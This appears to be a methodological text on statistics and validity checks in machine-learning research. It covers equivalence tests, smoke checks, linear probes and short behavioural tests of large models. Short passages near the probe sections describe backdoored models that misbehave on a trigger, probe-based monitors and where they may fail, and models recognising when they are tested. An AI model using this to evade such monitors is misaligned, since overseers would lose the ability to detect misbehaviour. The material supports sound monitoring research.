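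*There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), a reply to Yarkoni, argues that Yarkoni's standard is impossible to meet because nobody can define the full set of ways to test a concept like verbal overshadowing, and the concept is more than the sum of its tests. It also argues that psychologists already have two established ways to judge how far a finding reaches. They can try to refute the general claim or collect confirmations of it. The first approach is close to Mook's defence of artificial experiments.

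The objection applies to some kinds of claim about neural networks but not others. A program exactly defines the set of possible seeds and the set of items in an engineered domain, so a researcher can sample from both. There is no such list of reasonable recipes or architectures. A researcher who wants to make a claim about them can still test a few deliberately different ones and name them, as Wang and Liu did by reporting the range across both recipes.

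### Claims of no difference

Papers often report that a new method performs "on par" with an old one because the difference was not statistically significant. With two or three runs per method, even a large difference can fail to be significant. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, set out a better procedure. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest difference too small to matter. After it, the researcher declares the methods equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against $-\delta$ and one against $+\delta$.

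Knopov had earlier compared two training methods with two runs each, using a detection score on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The average scores were within 0.006 of each other, but the test could not establish that the methods were equivalent to within 0.01. Knopov and Shvai later calculated that, given the spread between those runs, a test with two runs per method would establish equivalence only about 3% of the time. For an 80% chance, each method would need about twelve runs, even if the methods were identical.

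Two methods can also be equivalent in this sense and still differ reliably. With warm-up at 160 million parameters, the 90% interval puts SMem's perplexity between 1.5% and 1.8% above the Transformer's. Someone who had set a margin of 2% in advance could call the designs equivalent there, even though the Transformer did better with all three seeds, but someone who had set a margin of 1% could not. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore ask researchers to justify the margin when they report the result. They also ask them to average repeated tests of the same model first, so that each seed counts once.

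### Many cells tested, few reported

The more cells a grid has, the more likely it is that at least one will show an effect by chance. If a change does nothing in any of 20 independent comparisons, the probability that at least one reaches the 5% significance level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The largest measured gain also tends to overstate the true gain. When 16 measured gains each have a standard error of 1 point and every true gain is zero, the largest will average about 1.8 points. A paper that reports only this cell may describe it accurately, but readers can't correct for the 15 it omits. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* discusses a related problem in psychology, where researchers' freedom to choose which words or questions to include in a test can produce false positives.

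A researcher can correct for multiple comparisons, most simply by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, but has to count all of them, including the unsuccessful ones. Reveron-Fonseca listed every run in a plan before its results existed. The correction for the main comparisons counted three, including one that was never run. The software also prevented the 64 new maps from being opened a second time for a different analysis. Reveron-Fonseca added some controls only after seeing part of the results and labelled them exploratory, including the one in which extra size without the time step made no measurable difference.

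## Integration smoke checks

An integration smoke check is a short run that researchers usually make before training a whole grid of test cells. It puts the parts of a system together (data, network, training program, scoring) and shows whether they run without breaking, but not whether any of them helps.

The name comes from hardware testing, where an engineer switches on a newly built circuit board and, if it smokes, tests nothing else until it is fixed. Programmers borrowed the term for a quick test that covers a program's most important functions but not the details. Researchers use several similar terms, often loosely. The table shows how they usually differ, with a possible example of each for Larson's memory network.

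| Term | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Does one piece of code give the right answer in a known case? | Store a value at full strength, look up its key and check that the same value comes back |
| Smoke check | Do all the parts run together? | Train for 50 steps, save the network, reload it and ask it one question |
| Sanity check | Does the system do what any working version must do? | Check that an untrained network scores about 3.1%, the rate for guessing |
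| Pilot study | Which settings and how many repeats does the experiment need? | Train two seeds of each design to see how much their scores vary |
| Experiment | Does the change have an effect? | Train both designs with several seeds and compare their recall |

*State Space Attention* (2026) compares its own design with a rival method that shrinks a Transformer's cache. The rival has a setting that controls how much it discards, and three pilot runs tested three values of it. Each run lasted 390 updates, about 4% of the full 9,560. A rule fixed before training selected the value that kept closest to 576 tokens, which turned out to be one that kept 521. The rule was based on cache size, not accuracy, so a lucky benchmark score could not affect the choice.

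### Smoke tests for machine-learning libraries

Herbold and Haar (2020), in *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, studied how much such simple tests can catch. They wrote 22 tests for classification algorithms, which sort examples into classes, and reused 15 of them for clustering algorithms, which look for groups in unlabelled data. Each test fed valid data to an algorithm and checked only whether the program crashed. Two tests used ordinary data. Most of the others used awkward data, such as numbers close to the largest a computer can store, columns of zeros, or examples that all belonged to one class.

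Herbold and Haar ran the tests on 72 algorithms from three mature, widely used libraries and found 11 unknown bugs. Two of them could use up all of a computer's memory and crash other programs. Only 4 of the 22 tests found anything, and the one whose data had the largest numbers found 8 of the 11 bugs. The two tests with ordinary data found none. New research code probably fails on ordinary data more often than a mature library does, but a researcher who tries only typical inputs will still miss bugs like these.

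Six of the bugs might have escaped a test that used only the default settings. For one decision-tree program, trying every combination of settings would have required 2,304 versions, so Herbold and Haar changed one setting at a time and needed 28. As with one-at-a-time ablations, this can miss a fault that appears only when two unusual settings are combined. They also tried the tests on one type of neural network in TensorFlow, a deep learning library, and found no bugs, which is unsurprising because they tested such a small part of the library.

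None of these 22 tests checked whether the answers were right, so a classifier that ran without errors but got every example wrong would have passed them all.

### Memorising a tiny dataset

A popular sanity check for a new training program is to train the network on a tiny dataset, from a few examples to about a thousand, until it has memorised them. Overfitting like this is easy for a network of reasonable size, so failure usually means a fault in the set-up. For instance, the learning rate may be far too low, or the program may be cutting off the answers before they reach the network.

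If the network succeeds, the training loop can carry information from inputs to outputs and adjust the weights. That is useful to know before an expensive run, but it doesn't show that the network will work on new examples, since a large enough network can memorise even random labels. The network could also memorise the answers to a thousand of Larson's questions without using the pairings in the text.

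The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Suppose a bug sets a language model's target to the token it has just read instead of the next one. The loss falls almost to zero, because the network only has to copy. When the model then generates text, it repeats the same token forever. A researcher who watched only the loss would count this as a pass, but asking the model to write out a memorised example would expose the bug. A falling loss can mislead even without a known bug. In Larson's experiment, the training loss also fell for the two designs that never learned the task.

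### Why passing is weak evidence of benefit

Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 new modules, of which 200 are useful and 800 are not. Useful modules pass the smoke check 95% of the time and useless ones 90% of the time, because a module can run perfectly well and do no good. So 190 useful modules and 720 useless ones pass. If $U$ means "the module is useful", the chance that a module which passed is useful is

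$$P(U \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{190}{190 + 720} \approx 0.21$$

Passing raises the probability that a module is useful from 20% to about 21%. Of the 90 modules that fail, 10 are useful, so failing lowers it to about 11%. A failure also proves that something in this set-up is broken, and the error message often helps to locate it. The fault may be an ordinary bug in a good idea, so it makes sense to fix it and rerun the check.

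The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how much more often useful modules pass than useless ones. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. An experiment that detects a useful module 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time has a ratio of 16, and a positive result would raise the same 20% probability to 80%. Ten independent passes of the smoke check would raise it only to 30%, and repeated runs of the same code are far from independent.

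A pass is much better evidence that the system runs. If one set-up in ten has a serious fault and the check catches 70% of such faults, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 3%. A check catches more faults when it exercises more of the system. In *ModularRSI* (2026), an AI agent rewrites parts of the software around a language model. Before the system keeps a change, it runs two randomly chosen tasks to look for errors, in addition to a code check and a review. An error that affects one task in ten would get past those two runs 81% of the time. The system would need to run 29 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching it.

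### A smoke job kept apart from the results

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies a method for calculating guaranteed limits on a network's output when its inputs can vary within set ranges. In one part, small networks classified film reviews as positive or not after processing up to 1,024 words of filler. Xie and Alanwar used a single smoke job to settle the practical details, following rules they had written beforehand. For example, if a type of run needed more than 122 GB of memory, they would shorten the filler to 512 words.

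The first version of the job recorded 122.6 GB of memory use, which triggered that rule. But the figure included memory that an earlier step had reserved, and the run itself used only 36.9 GB. Xie and Alanwar corrected the measurement before any of the main runs and left the threshold unchanged. They report that the two 120-step training jobs they discarded produced no result data.

Under another rule, they would phase in an extra loss term gradually if it started too high. In Mamba networks, which have a fixed-size memory, the term's median over the first 50 steps that used it was about 0.75, far below the limit of 5, so they used it at full weight. In the full runs of 21,000 steps, two of the three Mamba networks trained with this term and no other remedy got fewer than 60% of the reviews right, even without filler. Guessing gets about half right, and networks trained without the term averaged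 81%. The smoke job had correctly shown that the term did not start too high, but 50 steps were far too few to show how training would end.

### Runs that finish and are still wrong

Bering (2026), in *ZenBrain*, describes a memory system for AI agents with seven layers modelled partly on human memory. On a benchmark of 500 questions about long conversation histories, the program tested under that name answered 47.7% correctly, close to two rival systems, Letta (48.4%) and Mem0 (47.2%). But in a corrected version of the paper, Bering discloses that this program was a Python version of a scoring class (a self-contained piece of code) from the test software, not the seven-layer system. The original class is about ninety lines long. The score therefore doesn't show how well the seven-layer system would do.

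The corrected paper also describes runs that finished but gave wrong results. One program needed an access key to turn text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. When the key was missing, the program used placeholders and kept running. In that run the layered design beat a simpler flat one, but with real embeddings the flat design scored 0.059 and the layered one 0.058. In a run of Mem0, the program should have emptied the memory after each question, but it deleted at most 100 of about 494 facts. As a result, 89.8% of the facts Mem0 retrieved belonged to other questions. After Bering fixed the fault, the share of relevant facts among Mem0's top five rose from 16% to 68%.

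Both runs would have passed a check that tested only for crashes. Counting the facts left after a reset would have caught the Mem0 fault, and comparing the embeddings of two sentences with the same meaning would probably have exposed the placeholders. In Bering's production system, two components store nothing because they try to write to database columns that the table definitions don't contain. An ordinary smoke check that saves one memory and reads it back would reveal this.

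Researchers can also check that they are testing the program they mean to test. For one comparison in *CRAFT* (2026), a study of software for robot agents, the researchers used smoke runs to check that the program was using the intended classes. For some other components, they replaced private data with dummy values and required every decision to stay the same. A changed decision would have meant that the component was using information it should not have had. The paper reports that not every component went through all of these tests.

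In *OpenLanguageModel*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) went further and checked the numerical outputs of their software library, which builds and trains small language models. They copied weights from independent versions of three model families into four-layer networks built with the library, and the raw outputs agreed to within 0.0000004. This is strong evidence that the library computes those networks correctly. They leave tests of quality at full scale to future work.

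### From "it runs" to "validated at 7B"

Suppose a team has found that a module improves a network of 100 million parameters. The team then puts the module into a model with 7 billion parameters (7B), trains for 200 steps and sees no errors. An engineer notes that the module "runs inside a 7B model without errors". In the project summary this becomes "tested in a 7B model", and in the paper's abstract it becomes "validated at 7B". Readers will take that to mean that the module also improves a 7B model, which nobody has measured.

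The module may not have done anything during the run. Engineers often set a new module's output to zero at the start so that it doesn't disrupt a trained model. If the output is still close to zero after 200 steps, as it may be, the run has mostly tested the original model. A falling loss wouldn't show that the module helped, because the loss might have fallen just as much without it.

To find out whether the module helps, the team needs a control arm, the same model trained on the same data without the module. It also needs an outcome measure, such as the loss on held-out text, and runs long enough for a benefit to appear. Before starting, the team should set a margin, the smallest gain that would justify using the module. It then needs to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

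Suppose the team sets a margin of 0.01 and, like Larson, requires the whole 95% interval to lie above it. If the gain varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 0.005, the average gain would have to exceed 0.022 with three pairs and 0.016 with five. Five pairs mean ten full training runs, which may cost too much at this size. If the team can afford only one pair, it can still report the difference, as long as it states that it used one seed.

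A paper can report smoke checks without mixing them up with results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, lists its software components in a table. The entry for the main experiment gives 3,072 runs across eight models. The entry for the component that loads models reports only that an integration check passed with one model of half a billion parameters. The team with the 7B model could write:

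> As a smoke check, we trained a 7-billion-parameter model containing the module for 200 steps with one seed. It ran, saved and reloaded without errors, but we did not measure whether the module helps at this size.

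## Probes of a network's internal activity

A smoke check only confirms that a network runs. To learn what happens inside it, researchers often train probes, as Larson did, to read properties from its internal activity. Probes take little compute to train and often score close to 100%, so researchers can easily conclude more from them than the results support.

### How to train and score a linear probe

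Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained small four-layer networks on engineered tasks. In the task called Parity, a network reads a string of zeros and ones and says at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. At each position, every layer produces a list of 128 numbers, its activations. Jiang tested whether a layer's activations contain the odd-or-even answer in roughly this way:

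1. Run the trained network on many strings without changing its weights, and save the layer's activations at every position.
2. Label each saved list with the correct answer, which a program can compute from the string.
3. Set aside a fifth of the strings for testing. Whole strings go into one set or the other, so the probe never trains on part of a test string.
4. Fit the probe to the remaining strings.
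5. Measure how often it is right on the strings set aside.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write a linear probe as

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. For Parity, the probe multiplies each of the 128 activations by a weight, adds up the products and answers "odd" if the total passes a threshold. Its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.

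A non-linear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own, so it can combine activations in more complicated ways. Jiang's non-linear probe beat the linear one by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered most, but by 6 points at one earlier layer.

Many papers report AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the property than to a randomly chosen example without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

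### Three claims that people confuse

A high probe score can tempt a researcher to make any of these claims:

- **Readable:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
- **Simply represented:** the property has a simple and prominent place in the activations, such as one of the main directions in which they vary.
- **Used:** the network relies on the property to produce its output.

A probe's score is evidence only that a property can be read from the network's activity, not that the network uses it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a language model had chosen the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer, just before the output, still picked the right answer 73.9% of the time, against about 2% for guessing.

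### Control tasks and selectivity

Because researchers train the probe too, a high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network had worked out. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. The researcher trains the same kind of probe again on a control task, in which the labels are random, and calculates

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

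Suppose a probe has to tell nouns from verbs, and the control task gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label. A large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points. Since it can memorise arbitrary labels for words, it may also have memorised which words are nouns. A small probe scores 95% and 60%, a selectivity of 35 points, so its slightly lower score on the real task is much better evidence about the network.

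Jiang ran control tasks for Parity and two other tasks. In one, the network tracks how many brackets are open. In the other, it tracks which of six possible orders three objects are in as they change places. For the controls, Jiang swapped whole sequences of labels between strings, using ten shuffles and three seeds.

| Task | Real probes | Control probes | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
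| Open brackets | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Order of three objects (Transformer) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The control probes did no better than guessing from the position in the string alone, so the real probes had not succeeded by memorising labels. Selectivity is lower on Parity only because guessing is right half the time, which limits selectivity to 0.50. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score, the probes score about 1 on Parity and brackets and 0.93 on the three objects.

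*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) counts a probe as successful only if its margin over probes trained on shuffled labels is statistically significant and at least 5%.

Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal whether a probe is reading the intended property or something correlated with it, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses probes for detecting whether a model saw certain texts in training. One earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 when the seen and unseen texts came from different periods, so it could have used differences in topic or style. On two other comparisons without a gap in time, its AUROC was 0.540 and 0.519.

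Braun therefore also estimates how well surface differences separate the texts, and subtracts this from the probe's result. This correction is uncertain, and allowing for that uncertainty raised the p-value of Braun's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

### Removing one direction does not remove the information

To test whether a network uses a property, researchers often delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the network can still do its task. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the altered activations are

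$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Many researchers take a large fall in accuracy after a deletion as evidence that the network needs the information, and no fall as evidence that it doesn't. Both conclusions assume that the deletion removed the information. Jiang checked this by training a new probe on the altered activations, and found that the deletion had removed only one way of reading the information, which was still there. On Parity, the original probe for a Mamba network scored 0.987 and the new one 0.988. For a Transformer on the bracket task, both probes scored 1.000.

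Jiang gives a simple case in which two activations both equal the answer $y$, so $h = (y, y)$, and a probe happens to read the first. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second activation without any loss. The deletion makes the network's accuracy collapse if the network also reads the first activation, but has no effect if it reads the second. The network uses $y$ in both cases, so the effect on accuracy doesn't show whether it depends on $y$.

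In a better test, the researcher removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe, removes that direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The researcher then removes all these directions while the network runs. Removing many directions can harm the network's performance whatever they contain, so the researcher also removes an equal number of random directions for comparison.

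For Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, Jiang had to remove 66 directions on average before probes on Parity scored only 0.517. The network then lost 97% of its accuracy above chance, while removing random directions did not reduce its accuracy. Across Parity and the three-object task, Jiang tested ten combinations of task and network design. In nine of them, the networks lost between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance, compared with at most 4% when random directions were removed. These networks had lost less than 5% when only one direction was removed, which would have suggested that they hardly used the information.

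The test does not always give a clear answer. On the bracket task, probes could still partly read the depth after Jiang removed 100 of the 128 directions. Removing 100 random directions also did a lot of damage. With pretrained networks of 130 and 160 million parameters, the probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Information can also survive in a form that linear probes miss, and the deleted directions may carry other things the network needs. In one Parity run, the probes fell to chance after 23 deletions and the network lost no accuracy, so its accuracy did not depend on the linearly readable answer at that layer.

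Another of Jiang's findings did not hold at a larger size. In small networks trained to report the type of the most recent open bracket, that type could be read from the third layer, but in networks trained only to report the nesting depth, it could not. At 1.4 billion parameters, this difference disappeared when Jiang compared models that were equally accurate at their tasks.

### Untrained networks can pass too

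A wide network with random weights computes hundreds of different functions of its input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function, so a linear probe may succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Training the probe on shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this, because the untrained network does contain information from the input.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated the problem by converting two numbers into 256 wave-like signals and feeding these to a small network. A linear probe could recover the two numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it was about 100 units wide.

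They then reversed the question and asked how much of the variation in the activations $f(x)$ the known properties $z(x)$ could explain:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - \mathbb{E}f \rVert^2}$$

Here $W$ and $\mu$ are the best-fitting values. The result was about 0.2 for untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.78 for networks trained to report the two numbers, and 0.99 when training also penalised large weights. The ordinary probe scored 1.000 with both kinds of training, so it could not show which networks were organised mainly around the two numbers.

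Kutluozen and colleagues also tested DINOv3, a pretrained image model, on computer-drawn scenes of people and animals. A linear probe explained 88% of the variation in the figures' positions, compared with 33% for an untrained copy of the model. However, the untrained copy's score rose to 66% when they tuned the probe's penalty on large weights, so the probe's settings accounted for much of the gap.

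The positions explained 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the untrained copy's. Training had made the positions more prominent, but most of the variation reflected other things. The directions also partly carried over to a second drawing style, where the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy.

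A property can be easier to read from a network's activations yet explain a smaller share of them. Across three sizes of DINOv3, positions were most readable in the largest model but explained the smallest share of its activations. On two standard image benchmarks, properties were more readable in a pretrained model than in its untrained copy but explained less of the pretrained model's activations.

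### Which probes survive a change of coordinates

Two networks can behave identically and still have different activations. For example, one could double every number in its last layer and halve the weights that read them. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove how far the last layers of such networks can differ. They assume that the networks' final step is linear, that both last layers have the same width and that neither network has redundant dimensions there. If the networks then give every possible output the same score on every input, their last-layer activations differ only by an affine change of coordinates:

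$$h' = Ah + c$$

where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ is a fixed shift.

If a probe can read a property from one of these networks, the same kind of probe should be able to read it from the other. Lee and Kondor asked which kinds of probe guarantee this and are also shallow, meaning that the scoring functions they allow form a finite-dimensional linear space. They proved that, apart from the trivial space containing only zero, the only such spaces consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares of activations and products of pairs of them.

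A polynomial probe keeps its form when the coordinates change. For example, if each activation in a quadratic formula becomes a weighted sum of other activations, the formula is still quadratic. But a probe limited to 50 particular products can't keep to that limit, because one product can turn into thousands. In a test with 20 random changes of coordinates, Lee and Kondor converted a full quadratic probe almost exactly, but the restricted probe did far worse than always guessing the average.

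Linear probes can miss information that a slightly more complex probe detects easily. When the task was to detect whether two yes-or-no values matched, a linear probe was 50.1% accurate and a quadratic probe was 100% accurate.

The theorem is exact only for the last layer, and it depends on the definition of "shallow". A probe with one small hidden layer can also be adapted to a change of coordinates by adjusting its first set of weights, but the theorem excludes it because adding two such probes together can require a larger hidden layer. The theorem specifies which probes are allowed, but it doesn't determine which one training will find. A penalty on large weights, like the one that affected DINOv3's untrained copy, can lead to a different probe when the coordinates change.

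### When the wording decides the result

Researchers want to know whether language models recognise when someone is testing them, because a model that does might behave differently. One method averages a model's activations over prompts that announce a test and subtracts the average over ordinary prompts. The difference is a direction, and researchers score it by how well it separates other test prompts from ordinary ones. Two studies that used this method reached different conclusions about whether the score rises or falls as models get larger.

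In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then tried all 36 pairs with the same task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, which includes both published results. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. With only four models, random numbers could easily produce both signs. But the trend for each pair was much the same on separate halves of the test items, so the wording did affect the trend.

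Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from how each model responded to each wording, so adding test items would barely make the comparison between models more reliable. Its reliability was 0.018 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlimited items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Using one prompt creates the same problem that Yarkoni identified in using a single video of one face.

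The prompts used for scoring also differed so obviously that a classifier that only counted words could separate them with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built from shuffled labels reached 70% to 116% of one study's published scores. A score from a single wording is no basis for comparing models, though these results don't show that models can't recognise tests.

### When a failed probe means something

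Larson's probes failed on the memory tables even though the network needed the first table for recall, so the values were probably there in a form the probes couldn't read. A probe can also fail because the researcher used too few examples, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how many examples a probe needs to detect information about social groups. In their model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts contains a clue to the group, such as "he" or "she", and the rest are neutral. The distance between the two groups' activations, relative to their spread, is $s$. The highest possible AUROC is

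$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms cover what can happen when someone draws one text from each group: both contain a clue, only one does, or neither does and the probe has to guess.

In the six language models that Hai and Li studied, $s$ was above 8, so a probe was almost perfect when every text contained a clue. If only 30% of the texts contain one, the maximum AUROC under the formula is about 0.755 for the same models. Under the formula's assumptions, this limit applies to non-linear probes too.

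A weak signal is easy to miss in a small sample. Suppose 10% of the texts contain a clue and the researcher uses a 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting the signal requires a test set of about 230 texts, and a test with only 100 would miss the signal about half the time. If 1% of the texts contain a clue, the test set needs about 21,000. Researchers usually train and test on rotating parts of the same data, which adds noise, and the correction Hai and Li use for this roughly doubles the required sizes. If the test set is smaller than required, an auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is unbiased.

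### Probes as monitors

Shallow probes suit monitoring because a monitor only needs to detect a problem, not explain it. A linear probe needs just one multiplication for each activation the model has already produced. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on models trained to misbehave when their input contained a trigger, such as a particular year. A direction built from simple questions and answers, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers thought it worked because the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have separated the cases. Misbehaviour that changes the activations less could be harder to detect.

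A probe trained on one model can sometimes be used to monitor another. Lee and Kondor trained probes on a Qwen model and transferred them to Mistral, a model from a different family, without using any labels from Mistral. The probe for positive or negative sentiment had an AUROC of 0.975 on the Qwen model and 0.972 on Mistral. The probe for attempts to get around a model's safety rules fell from 0.974 to 0.669. A monitor therefore needs to be tested on the model it will be used on.

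Linear probes can overfit when there are too few examples, although people often choose them because they are hard to overfit. Hai and Li simulated 300 examples with 768 activations each and no difference between the groups. The simplest estimate of $s$ was 3.24, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.99. Estimating $s$ from separate halves of the data reduced it to 0.50.

Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for early detection and for suggesting what to investigate next, but not for judging whether a model is safe. The table gives the strongest claim that each result supports.

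| Result | Strongest supported sentence |
|---|---|
| Jiang's control tasks | "A linear probe can read the odd-or-even answer from these networks, and it did not succeed by memorising labels." |
| Jiang's removal of one direction | "Removing this direction changed the network's accuracy by this much." |
| Jiang's repeated removal on Parity and the three-object task | "In nine of ten combinations, the networks lost most of their accuracy above chance without these directions, and almost none without random ones." |
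| Kutluozen and colleagues' test of DINOv3 | "Training made the figures' positions more prominent in the activations, but most of the variation has other sources." |
| Lee and Kondor's theorem | "Polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only non-trivial finite-dimensional linear spaces of probes that survive every affine change of coordinates." |
| Noël's 36 pairs of wordings | "Across these four models, the wording of the prompts decided whether the score rose or fell with size." |
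| A failed probe with enough examples by Hai and Li's formula | "This test had an 80% chance of detecting a signal of the stated size, and did not detect one." |

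## Short behavioural tests of large models

Most people who study large commercial models can't train probes on them, because the companies keep the models' internal activity private. Researchers instead send prompts and grade the answers. These behavioural tests are often thin, meaning they use few prompts, few repeats or only one kind of task, and many thin tests take an afternoon.

### What a few trials can rule out

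Suppose a model handles 20 prompts without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean result in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 20 trials this is 13.9%. The hospital that checked 3,000 notes for lost doses could use the same formula.

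| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still open (95% confidence) | Chance that a model failing 1 time in 100 gets this clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |

The formula works for successes too. A model that fails all 20 prompts could still have a true success rate of up to 14%.

Comparisons between models need even more trials. If two models each get 20 prompts and the first makes no mistakes, the second has to make at least five for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level on Fisher's exact test. Three failures against none is weak evidence that the first model is better, because a gap at least that large would turn up about 23% of the time if the two were equally reliable.

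### Why similar prompts count as fewer trials

All of this assumes that the trials are independent, and prompts written from one template usually aren't. If a researcher takes "Anna has three apples" and changes only the name and the fruit, a model that gets one version right will probably get the others right too. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With $n$ prompts in groups of $m$, the effective number of trials is roughly

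$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if failing one prompt says nothing about the others and 1 if a model always passes or fails a whole group together.

If 300 prompts are made from ten templates, with 30 versions of each and a within-template correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, they are equivalent to about 44 independent trials. A test with no failures can then rule out only failure rates above nearly 7%, whereas 300 independent trials would rule out rates above 1%. The researcher needs more templates rather than more versions, because ten templates with this correlation can never be equivalent to more than 50 independent trials.

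Repeating the same prompt usually adds even less. The developer NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, put 2,336 exam and competition questions to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 four times each. The model was either always right or always wrong on about 97% of them. The roughly 7,000 extra answers therefore added little information about its overall accuracy. Four repeats don't prove that a model is consistent, though, because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has an 81% chance of getting it right four times in a row.

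### Humanity's First Exam

People who rely on a model every day need it to be right every time, and ordinary benchmarks don't measure that. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests consistency with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with one original and three variants that change names, layouts or details. An original qualified only if at least three out of four people solved it without tools. At least one model in a small panel also had to get each question wrong during development.

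Kelly and colleagues then ran 18 models six times on every question, also without tools. Their strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly $c$ times out of six, that question contributes

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

and the family's score is the product of its four contributions. One slip in six runs gives 5/15, so it cuts the family's score by two thirds.

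The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. The table shows five of the 18 models. Its third column gives the score each would have if its errors were random.

| Model | Single try | 16 out of 16, if errors were random | 16 out of 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
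| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The measured scores are much higher than they would be if errors were random, because each model's errors cluster on particular questions. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try and more than 29 points apart on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points and explains a small part of that gap.

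Within a family, the correlation between results was only 0.09 to 0.20 for the twelve best models. By the formula above, the 544 questions are equivalent to 340 to 428 unrelated ones. A low correlation also means that a model can pass one version of a question and fail the next. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three versions together produced 11 in 324 runs. A researcher who had tested only one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

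These failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong. They also don't show that people are more consistent, because nobody asked people the same question six times. Individual people got 90.8% of the final original questions right, below the best models' single-try scores.

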